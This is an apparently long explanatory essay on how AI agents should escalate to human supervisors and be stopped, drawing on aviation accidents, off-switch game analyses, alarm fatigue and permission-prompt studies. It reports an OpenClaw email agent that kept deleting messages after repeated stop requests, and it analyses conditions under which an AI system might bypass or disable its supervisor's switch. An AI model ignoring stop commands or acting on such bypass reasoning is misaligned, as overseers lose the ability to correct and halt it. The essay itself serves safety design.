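| 1 | An oncoming vehicle comes into view. |
| 7 | The assistant answers "clear", which is true of the picture. |
| 8 | The answer reaches the car. |
| 11 | The oncoming vehicle reaches the van. |
| 12 | The car would finish passing the van if it had started at 8 seconds. |

If the car acts on the answer, it will be in the wrong lane when the other vehicle arrives. To prevent this, it can set the question to expire after six seconds. If the answer takes eight seconds, the car discards it, stays behind the van and asks again with a new picture.

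The six seconds must be counted from when the picture was taken. If the clock started when the assistant replied, the answer would appear valid until 13 seconds, and the car would pull out. This mistake is easy to make in software because the time of a reply is often simpler to record than the time of the evidence behind it.

An expiry time makes the car safe but doesn't help it get past the van. If assistants usually take eight seconds, most answers will expire before they arrive. The car would do better to watch the oncoming lane itself and ask about something that changes slowly, such as whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue. That answer might stay true for several minutes.

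The Avianca case shows a risk in putting times on answers. Controllers gave the crew a series of times at which to expect further clearance, 20:30, then 20:39, then 21:05. The NTSB could not establish why the crew kept holding for so long, but it thought they might have taken these estimates as firm times and used up their reserve fuel waiting for them. Anyone who puts a time on an answer should therefore say whether it is a forecast ("I expect to know by 02:05") or a limit ("don't act on this after 01:58").

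The case for expiry times relies more on this kind of reasoning than on trials. They add no speaking time if software adds them automatically, but each expired answer requires a second question and reply. In the van example, that takes another eight seconds, which matters little if the car is stopped on a quiet street but much more if it is stuck on a level crossing.

### Fixed words for urgency

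The simplest protection against a misread request is a word that obliges the listener to act. On the radio, "mayday" signals immediate danger, "pan-pan" signals an urgent problem that is not yet as serious, and "minimum fuel" is the milder warning described earlier. This is also the quickest remedy, because saying one of these takes a second or two, even if the pilot repeats it three times, as the standard form requires.

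The main evidence that standard emergency phrases work is the testimony of controllers, who said after the Avianca crash which words they would act on. This testimony is strong evidence of how listeners would respond, because the controllers' rules tied specific duties to those words, but it doesn't compare crews who used the words with crews who didn't. The NTSB also wanted the phrases to convey a quantity and suggested, for example, defining "emergency low fuel" to mean that the tanks would be empty in 20 minutes.

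A fixed word can fail if people are reluctant to use it. The investigators asked whether pilots who feared being cited for a violation or having to write a report might say "priority" when they needed emergency help. FAA officials confirmed that a pilot who declared such an emergency had to write a report and might have to answer questions, but said he would not face unwarranted action. A company that penalises its agent for every urgent call, justified or not, would similarly train it to choose a weaker word.

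### Asking again, more firmly

Many instructors in aviation and medicine teach graded assertiveness, in which a speaker who gets no adequate response becomes more direct at each attempt. The speaker typically asks a question, then states a concern, then proposes an action, and finally declares an emergency or takes over. The method is meant for junior staff, who may soften a warning out of respect for a senior colleague.

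The Avianca first officer became less clear as time passed. He made his clearest statement, that the flight could no longer reach Boston, at 20:46, but forty minutes later he was saying "I guess so". The flight engineer at Tenerife phrased his warning as a question both times and never told the captain to stop. The NTSB wrote that the Avianca crew should have raised the matter again with the next controller, either by asking whether he had received their low-fuel call or by declaring an emergency. It also recommended training in teamwork and communication.

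These accidents show what can happen when nobody raises the level of urgency, but not how often training in graded assertiveness would prevent similar accidents. A captain who ignores a question might also ignore a command.

The method also takes time. If each of four steps takes five seconds to say and ten seconds to wait for a response, the sequence lasts a minute, so a speaker with thirty seconds left should start at the last step. An agent's designers can make its wording more direct at set times before the deadline. They should also write the wording in advance, since a language model trained to be polite may otherwise soften it.

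### What read-back catches

Read-back is the best-measured of these remedies. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies of airport control towers from the 1990s in which pilots made errors in at most 1% of read-backs. Controllers failed to correct 40% of those errors, so at most about four instructions in 1,000 led to an uncorrected error. A more recent study of approach control found errors in 6% of read-backs. Controllers missed 92% of them, or about 55 per 1,000 instructions. Differences in method may explain much of this gap.

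Most of these errors do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimate that roughly one in 163,000 uncorrected read-back errors leads to a runway incursion, meaning that an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation. They use a rate of one read-back error an hour on each of about 1,000 tower frequencies, and their arithmetic requires all of them to be busy day and night for six years. Since traffic falls at night, the true risk per error is probably higher. Air traffic control has other safeguards, such as radar and the pilots' own view of the runway, but an AI agent that mishears "don't switch" as "switch" may have none.

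Read-back detects mishearing, but not wrong judgement. The Austin assistant could have repeated "no active signals" perfectly and still been wrong. Read-back also normally applies to instructions, not requests. The Avianca first officer repeated the headings and altitudes he was given, but when he said that the flight was running out of fuel, the tower controller just said "okay". Repeating the fuel warning would at least have made the controller put the problem into words. An escalation channel therefore needs read-back in both directions.

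It would be better for software to compare only the items in a read-back where an error could cause harm, which for the payments agent are the action, the database and the time. Software that flagged every difference would mostly raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at Kennedy airport and found many harmless differences between instruction and read-back. In one exchange, the pilot left out a right turn that was the obvious way to his destination, and the controller let it pass.

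Short messages make read-back more reliable. Studies in the 1990s found more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex, according to research for the FAA by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix. A ten-word read-back takes about four seconds at ordinary speaking speed, and the sender needs another second or two to confirm it.

Those seconds matter more on a shared channel. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) analyzed ten hours of recordings in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* and found that the radio was in use 35% of the time on average. The figure ranged from 21% to 64% in individual hours and was highest in dense traffic, bad weather and turbulence, when messages are most important. Speakers talked over one another in 1.6% of transmissions. A private phone line to the engineer avoids that problem.

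Lennertz and colleagues point out that text messages between controllers and pilots avoid read-back errors, and that the crew can reread them instead of relying on memory. But a controller can still send the wrong instruction, and a pilot can still misread it. An AI agent that calls an engineer should also send a text, so that the engineer can check times and names without asking the agent to repeat them.

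### Checking only the answers that raise risk

A second check of the answer could catch a wrong judgement like the one in Austin, but checking every answer would double the number of questions. In the earlier figures, assistants say "No" 116 times in 1,000 encounters. If a second check takes ten seconds, checking only the "No" answers adds about 1.2 seconds per encounter on average, compared with ten seconds for checking every answer.

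If the second assistant is also right 98% of the time and makes mistakes independently, the number of wrong "No" answers that get through falls from 18 in 1,000 encounters to fewer than one. This estimate is too optimistic, because two people looking at the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistake. A new picture from a different camera, or a few more seconds of video, would make the second assistant's judgment more independent of the first's.

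The rule also requires someone to decide beforehand which answer is riskier. That is easy for a car stopped for a school bus, because staying put is nearly always safer. It is harder for a car stopped on a railway crossing, where both moving and waiting could be dangerous and a ten-second check might cause an accident. In such cases, the designers should improve the first question and leave out the second.

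### The payments request, rewritten

Suppose the agent calls the engineer at 01:50. Switching to the backup takes two minutes, so her answer is useful only until 01:58. The agent has checked a sample of the backup's records and is 90% sure that the copy is sound. A bad request might be:

> Hi, we're having some trouble with the payments database and may need priority on it. Is the backup okay to use?

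"Trouble" and "priority" don't tell her that there is a deadline. "Okay to use" also blurs a question about the copy with a request for permission, so "yeah, should be" would settle neither. A better request would be:

> I need a decision by 01:58. The payments database is down and may not be fixed before the 02:00 batch. Should I switch to the backup copy or hold the batch? I've sampled the backup and found no errors, but I haven't checked most of it. Please say "switch", "hold" or "can't tell". If I hear nothing by 01:58, I'll hold the batch.

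This takes about half a minute to say. The company and its engineers would have to agree beforehand that "urgent request" means a decision is due within ten minutes and that the engineers must give one of the three replies. The agent states its evidence first because the engineer, unlike the assistant in Austin, is not looking at the same scene and has nothing else to judge by.

If she says "hold" or "can't tell", the agent repeats her answer and holds the batch. If she says "switch", the riskier answer, it replies, "Switching payments to the backup, which is mostly unchecked. Please confirm." The exchange takes about eight seconds. On the scale used earlier, a minute's wait is a loss of 1 and a wrong switch is a loss of 100, so eight seconds is a loss of about 0.13. If 2% of her answers are wrong, the average loss from wrong answers is 2, so confirming is worthwhile if it catches at least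 one in fifteen errors. If only a few seconds remain before 01:58, there is no time to confirm and the agent should hold.

Her permission expires at 01:58, or earlier if the facts behind it change. If the agent finds a damaged record at 01:54, it should call her again instead of relying on what she said at 01:52. If it finishes the repair first, it no longer needs to switch and should tell her so.

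She might also say that she wants to look at the logs before deciding. In that case the agent calls back at 01:55 and repeats the question with the time left. At 01:57 it uses its shortest and firmest version, which takes about ten seconds:

> Urgent. Switch payments to a mostly unchecked backup, or hold the batch? I'll hold at 01:58 unless you say "switch".

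## Refusing intervention: when a system may decline and when it is wrong to

So far the engineer has mostly answered what the agent asked her. She can also step in unasked, and then the agent has to respond. Suppose it is 01:54, the agent is moving records into the repaired table, and she calls back. It could turn her down in four ways:

- It declines an offer of help. She offers to repair the last table by hand, and the agent answers that it will finish within a minute and that two sets of edits would clash.
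- It asks for a delay. She tells it to stop, and it asks for 20 seconds to finish a group of records that would otherwise be left half moved.
- It rejects advice. She suggests restoring last night's copy, and the agent doesn't, because that copy lacks today's payments.
- It ignores a stop command. She tells it to stop, and it carries on.

The engineer can still insist after the agent offers help, asks for a delay or gives advice, but not if it ignores a stop command. Asking for a delay can have the same effect as ignoring the command if the agent asks again each time the delay runs out, much as one of the Electric Elves assistants postponed a single meeting almost 50 times.

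### The argument for refusing

The argument for letting a system refuse assumes that the system has more information than the supervisor at that moment, that interrupting it midway would be worse than letting it finish, and that there is no time to explain. If all three assumptions are true, obeying the supervisor would cause harm that she would want to avoid.

The first premise is often half true. The agent has read the logs and knows which records it has moved. An engineer on the phone lacks that information, but she may know that the bank has agreed to a later batch or that a colleague is editing the same table. More facts also don't guarantee better judgement, as the overconfident models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests showed.

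The main objection to this argument is that a system most needs intervention when it is mistaken about the first premise. If the agent is corrupting the records because it has misread their format, it will believe that it knows the format and that the engineer does not, so the case for refusing will look as strong to it as if it were right.

Some steps are more dangerous to interrupt than to finish. An airliner that has passed its decision speed on the runway should normally take off even if an engine fails, because it no longer has room to stop. Software is usually safer to interrupt. Most databases can group changes so that an interrupted group is undone completely, and an agent that has to move 40,000 records can move them 400 at a time. If stopping midway would be disastrous, that is often because somebody designed the job without a safe place to stop. Even when a step is too dangerous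 to interrupt, the system is justified in finishing only that step, not the whole job.

The third premise is rarely true when minutes remain, because a system needs only about five seconds to say, "Four hundred payments are half moved. I can stop safely in twenty seconds." The premise can be true when only seconds remain, but then the system also has no time to check the other two premises carefully.

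### Limits on refusal

One reply to the objection is to allow a delay only if the system gives a reason and an end time. If it reports "20 seconds, because 400 payments are half moved", the engineer can judge whether the reason justifies the wait and will notice when the time is up, which she couldn't do if it reported only "nearly done". But the system supplies both the reason and the estimate, so a mistaken system may get them wrong.

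On a stricter view, the system must always honour a stop, whatever its own assessment. This protects the company when the system is mistaken, because obeying no longer depends on the system's judgement. However, some stops will be mistakes, and obeying them will cause some harm.

The company can reduce that harm by defining beforehand what stopping means. A driverless car told to stop on a railway crossing should clear the tracks first. The definition needs a time limit, or the agent could use "reaching a safe point" as an excuse to finish the job. For example, the company could give the agent ten seconds to complete or undo its current step without starting anything new. Separate software then ends the agent's processes whether or not it is ready. Operating systems often close programs this way, first requesting a shutdown and then forcing it.

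The remaining option is to decide in advance who has priority in a particular kind of conflict. This suits conflicts that happen too fast for discussion. Aviation adopted it after a collision in which two crews followed different rules.

### Opposite orders: Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, collision-avoidance equipment that detects nearby aircraft directly and issues instructions to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

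According to the German accident investigator, the BFU, the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. About seven seconds later, their TCAS issued a command to climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS command, repeated his order. Meanwhile, the DHL crew followed their own TCAS command to descend. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

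The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, since he had given it no order.

The BFU recommended giving TCAS priority, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, changed its procedures in 2003. Unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, a pilot now follows a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller, and reports this by radio. The controller must then stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

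Here the argument for refusing a human's instruction succeeds. TCAS measures the other aircraft's distance directly, while the controller works from a radar picture that is several seconds old. Reversing partway wastes the height already gained, and nobody has time to discuss it. But people assessed these reasons in advance, for one manoeuvre that lasts less than a minute, using equipment they had tested for that purpose. The pilot may also still disregard TCAS. A company could give its agent similar priority for one narrow action, such as completing a database write that has already begun, but a rule that the agent usually knows best would be far too broad.

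### The off-switch game

For most conflicts nobody has measured whose judgement is better, so the system would have to estimate it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse that problem with a simple model. A robot wants whatever is good for a person but is unsure whether a certain action would be. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the person
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off
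- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who always judged correctly would allow the action when it was good and block it when it was bad, so deferring to her would yield 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to such a person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

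Real supervisors make mistakes. If she errs at rate e, she blocks that share of the good actions and allows the same share of the bad ones. Deferring then yields

> 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring to the human is better than acting at once as long as the human's chance of being wrong, e, is below the robot's own, which is 0.4. When mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a robot that would otherwise act should defer to anyone less likely to be wrong than it is.

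Time pressure raises the supervisor's error rate, e. If she errs 10% of the time with ten minutes to think, deferring to her yields 5. If she errs 45% of the time with fifteen seconds to think, deferring yields only 1.5, and acting at once is better. But this result depends on the stakes being equal. Suppose a bad action loses 50 instead of 10. Acting at once then yields −14, and deferring yields 6 − 26e, which is positive only while e is below about 23%. With the rushed supervisor, both options have negative expected value, so the robot should switch itself off.

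The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes. In the original example, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting alone, if the supervisor approves everything, and 0 if the supervisor blocks everything, perhaps from habit. Deferring is therefore worse than acting alone only when the supervisor blocks too many good actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an extreme example of a poor supervisor: a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, which should not offer the child an off switch. The example is a good reason to decide before the journey who may stop the car, but a poor one for having the car assess a person's competence each time somebody tells it to stop.

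In the original off-switch game, the person mostly errs when little is at stake, but a supervisor with fifteen seconds to decide may also get important decisions wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and found that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics. Somebody still has to estimate those statistics for a particular supervisor under particular conditions.

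### What an overconfident system gets wrong

The main objection to refusal is that the system may be overconfident, and the game measures how much it would lose as a result. Suppose the action still has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot believes the chance is 90%. It will then refuse to defer to anyone it expects to be wrong more than 10% of the time. If its supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the robot acts alone and gets 2 on average, whereas it would have gotten 4 by deferring.

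Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, more uncertainty strengthened the agent's incentive to defer, but beyond a point it reduced the value the agent produced. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

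A stop command should lower the agent's confidence that it is acting correctly, because a supervisor is more likely to send one when something is wrong. The game covers a single decision before the robot acts, but the same reasoning applies to a stop that arrives during the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the payments agent is 90% sure it is moving the records correctly. The engineer would tell it to stop in 80% of cases where it was damaging them and in 5% of cases where it wasn't. Over 1,000 such nights, she would send 80 stops when the agent was damaging records and 45 when it wasn't. After a stop, the agent should therefore think it 64% likely (80 of 125) that it is doing damage.

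Suppose that repairing the effects of stopping midway means a loss of 30, while finishing a damaging step means a loss of 100. Asking for 20 seconds to finish would mean an average loss of 64, so the agent should stop immediately.

The agent learns less from a rushed engineer's commands. Suppose the agent moves the records correctly 90% of the time, and the engineer sends a stop in 60% of the damaging cases and 20% of the harmless ones. Then only 25% of her stops are justified, and finishing the step is slightly better than stopping. If the agent moves the records correctly only 70% of the time, 56% of her stops are justified, and finishing is much worse than stopping. The company should therefore set the length of any delay instead of leaving it to the agent.

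Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another important limit of the game, which is that the robot can learn whether the action is good only from the person's decision. If it could find out some other way, it might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself.

### Private information and short messages

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The assistant obtains code for the job, which is equally likely to be written for version 1.0 of the user's operating system (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code). The user knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which code it has. The table shows the value of running the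 code. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks before running the code, a user with version 1.0 should say no, because running it would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should say yes, because running it would be worth +2 on average. The average result over all four cases is 1.

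The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user answers as before, and their average payoff rises to 1.75. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have blocked for fear of a crash. So a system can have a reason to bypass its supervisor even if its goals match hers exactly and she reasons perfectly.

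In this example, if the assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" when it asked, the user could approve only the two good combinations. The average would then be 2, and the assistant could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a system able to tell the person everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Conversely, the system never needs to defer if the person can tell it everything she has observed.

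The results are less reassuring when the system can send some messages but cannot communicate everything it knows. In some constructed games, allowing the system one more possible message changes the best joint strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the person more information can have a similar effect. In a variant with three operating system versions, letting the user see the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.33, but the assistant then runs one of the two types of code without asking. Extra information helps the pair identify the good cases more precisely, but sometimes they can do so only if the system acts alone.

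An agent with time for only a short message falls into this middle range. But Garber and colleagues built their examples to prove that these effects can happen, and they leave open how often. Their model also has only one round and no penalty for asking the person. The best average result also does not show whether the system ought to bypass anyone because, as they point out, the payoffs in such a model may leave out things people care about.

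If the payments agent objects to stopping, it should briefly tell the engineer something she doesn't know that could change her mind, such as how many payments would be left half finished, rather than how confident it is.

### An email agent that kept deleting

A stop command also has to reach something that will act on it. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can connect to their email and other accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her posts on his blog.

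At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the computer hosting it. She later told the agent, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, that she had to kill all the processes there.

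The first-hand account from Meta's AI Alignment director supports the reports that the OpenClaw agent carried on after she told it to stop, though it consists only of her posts and a screenshot, with no published logs. Some headlines may overstate the damage, including *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* in Tom's Hardware. The agent described trashing and archiving hundreds of emails, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

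Two safeguards failed. The first was Yue's instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and do nothing until she approved. By her account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and the agent lost the instruction. When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said that it did and that it had violated it. That answer is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the instruction.

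The second safeguard was the stop command, and OpenClaw's code suggests why it failed. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, an undated change to the program, shows that the earlier version recognised a stop only if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages would have matched, since even "STOP OPENCLAW" has an extra word. If she was using that version, a bare "stop" would probably have worked, and Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her so.

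The change added 14 phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", but doesn't mention her case. "Do not do that" still wasn't recognized, although OpenClaw's FAQ now lists it.

If the software doesn't recognise a message as a stop command, it passes the message to the agent as ordinary conversation. The stop can then fail in several more ways:

- The message may have to wait. *streaming and queue mode*, a set of unofficial notes on configuring OpenClaw, describes a default that held every new message until the agent had finished its turn. The current default delivers messages during a run, but two optional settings still hold them until it ends.
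- The agent may be in the middle of a command. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that an ordinary message does not interrupt a tool that is already running. If that tool is looping through an inbox, it may finish before the agent reads the message.
- The language model has to interpret the message, and may give it less weight than the task it is working on.
- Some work may be running in the background. For such processes, the FAQ advises users to ask the agent to end them, which again relies on the agent to obey.

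Nobody has published enough detail to show which of these happened to Yue.

### Stopping from outside the conversation

A dependable stop command bypasses the language model. Separate software that the agent cannot alter should recognise the command, end whatever is running and withdraw the agent's access to any email account or database it is using. Withdrawing access matters because ending a program on one computer may not cancel work it has already started on another.

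The supervisor shouldn't have to remember a particular phrase to stop a system. Yue's messages were clear English, and a person in a hurry is likely to write something similar. A button avoids the problem, and on a phone call the engineer could press a single key. If the channel accepts words, the software must distinguish a stop command from a remark that contains "stop", such as "stop the newsletters from coming in". OpenClaw does this by matching whole messages. A long list of accepted phrases will cause a few accidental stops, but restarting an agent usually does far less harm than failing to stop it. The best phrases to leave out are those with another common meaning. The current FAQ no longer lists "wait", which people also say when they want a moment to think.

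The software should then confirm the stop and indicate to the supervisor what it ended. OpenClaw's reply to "/stop" includes the number of subsidiary agents it stopped. The payments engineer would also need to know which records the agent left half moved, and should get that information from the database because the agent is no longer running.

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that Yue's explicit instruction was the oversight mechanism and that it did nothing. This fairly describes her instruction to wait for approval. An instruction held only in a conversation can disappear, but an agent without permission to delete email can't delete any, even if the instruction is lost. Huang's description fits her order to stop less well, because a working stop command apparently existed and she didn't use the right words.

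Yue called it a rookie mistake. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, and she had become overconfident. She also had no reason to stop the agent during the test, so she was unlikely to discover that her way of stopping it didn't work. The payments company should have each engineer practice stopping the agent from her own phone while it is running a long command.

### Vehicles that reject advice

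Companies that run driverless vehicles openly let their software refuse advice from humans, but not commands to stop. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked several of these companies how their remote assistants work. Waymo replied that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Waymo called this fundamental to its safety model because the system on board remains the "real-time authority for safe operation."

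Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likewise says that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Markey received similar letters from three other companies. May Mobility wrote that its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Nuro wrote that its software is designed to override any input that could create a risk. Motional gave the example of a vehicle that detects an object in its planned path and does not proceed, whatever the assistant has suggested.

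Motional's example is a good case for refusal because the vehicle has a current view of the road, while the assistant may be looking at a picture a few seconds old. The refusal also leaves the vehicle standing still, which is very different from an agent refusing to stop.

The school bus case in Austin is the main reason to doubt that rejection is a reliable safeguard. Five weeks before Waymo defended its cars' ability to reject suggestions, one of them accepted an assistant's wrong answer and drove past a bus that was loading children. The case doesn't disprove Waymo's claim, since a car may be able to reject advice and still fail to do so. But a vehicle asks for help when it is uncertain, so it often has little basis for rejecting the answer. It can check for itself whether something is blocking its path. If it has to ask whether a bus's signals are active, it may be unable to tell that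 "No" is wrong.

The companies have published little that would help an outsider judge. Markey asked how often assistants' input changed a vehicle's plan. Aurora answered only that the frequency of assistance varies. May Mobility withheld its figures as confidential and said that such numbers could mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way. Nuro declined to give specific operational details in public. Motional reported that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss, but that doesn't show whether its vehicles had rejected any bad advice. None of the four companies said in its letter how many suggestions its vehicles had rejected.

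A count of rejections alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a high count could mean either that the advice was bad or that the vehicles rejected too much sound advice. The companies would have to report how often vehicles reject dangerous advice and how often they reject sound advice. They could measure both on a closed track or in simulation by deliberately giving some wrong answers. Suppose a vehicle received 1,000 answers, of which 20 were dangerous, and it rejected 15 of those along with 49 of the sound ones. Its 64 rejections might suggest caution, even though it acted on a quarter of the dangerous answers.

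## Needless requests and automatic approval

A supervisor's approvals are as hard to interpret as a vehicle's rejections. If the payments engineer approves 97 of every 100 requests, those 97 may all have been sound, or she may have stopped reading the requests.

### Why most requests are needless

An agent can be good at recognising danger and still send mostly needless requests, because danger is rare. Suppose 1 situation in 200 is dangerous, and the agent asks for approval in 95% of the dangerous situations and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 4,000 situations, 20 are dangerous and 3,980 are safe. The agent asks for approval in 19 of the dangerous situations and 199 of the safe ones, so about 9% of its 218 requests are warranted.

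On average, the engineer answers eleven or twelve requests for each one that matters, and there is a 40% chance that her first ten are all needless. If she approves everything unread, she is right 91% of the time. She should still read each request, because on the scale used for the payments example, the half minute it takes is a loss of 0.5, while a 9% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 9. But she spends the half minute every time and rarely sees the benefit, so she can easily start approving by habit.

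Once the supervisor starts approving requests automatically, the agent interrupts her 218 times and she stops none of the 20 dangerous actions. The threshold rule assigns a fixed penalty to each question, so it doesn't account for how a needless request makes her later answers less reliable.

### What alarm research found

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an alarm and the person responding to it as a single two-stage detector. They showed mathematically that the setting that works best for the alarm alone may work poorly for the pair, because the person's performance depends on how many alarms she has to handle.

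The table applies this idea to the 4,000 situations. It uses the standard signal detection model, in which a stricter threshold means fewer needless requests but more cases where a necessary request isn't made. The engineer's catch rates are invented.

| Safe situations flagged | Dangerous situations flagged | Requests | Warranted | Share of warranted requests she catches | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 20 |
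|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 816 | 2% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 95% | 218 | 9% | 30% | 5.7 |
| 1% | 83% | 56 | 29% | 70% | 11.7 |
| 0.25% | 69% | 24 | 58% | 80% | 11.0 |

An agent that flags 20% of safe situations misses almost no dangerous ones, but it gives the worst protection with this engineer. If the agent flags only 1% of safe situations, three or four dangerous actions never reach her, but she stops twice as many as she would at 5%.

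Experiments support the assumption that people respond less to unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task along with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. An engineer who did the same with the 218 requests, 19 of which were warranted, would examine fewer than two of the warranted ones.

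Hospital monitor alarms are about as unreliable as the requests in the example. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) covers every monitor alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, and 88.8% of the 12,671 heart rhythm alarms the researchers checked were false. *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) used video of nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had faced more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so something else about those busy periods may also have slowed them.

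Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding off when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms damaged both, while misses affected mainly reliance. An engineer who has had too many needless calls may therefore also doubt that a quiet agent is working properly.

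False alarms don't always have these effects. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied collision alerts at five American control centres. Almost half of the alerts were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the genuine ones. A likely reason is that controllers can check an alert against the traffic on their screens. The engineer at home can check a request only against what the agent tells her.

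### How people answer permission prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its programming agent. An earlier company post reported 93%. A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 91% of one set of 218 requests. But other evidence suggests that many users aren't reading the prompts.

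Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the alarm research, but fatigue during the session can't explain why testers missed five in six dangerous commands near the start. Some may already have had the habit of approving requests automatically, and others may not have understood the command. The test environment also put none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful. The company was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

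Smaller studies help explain why users approve requests without careful review. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

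There is little data on how long people look at an approval prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per prompt, and blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions.

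For another 44 people, a language model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for them to decide. Seven of these ten prompts concerned excessive actions, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, and people spent about twelve seconds on each prompt. They blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions, although the alarm research would predict better decisions.

One explanation is that 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody. Another is that people liked some of the extra actions. Most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Fewer, better-chosen requests help a supervisor notice a bad one, but she also has to know what the agent's instructions allow.

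### How oversight may wear down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision needs. They consider this more serious than an engineer's fatigue, which a break or a quieter day might cure.

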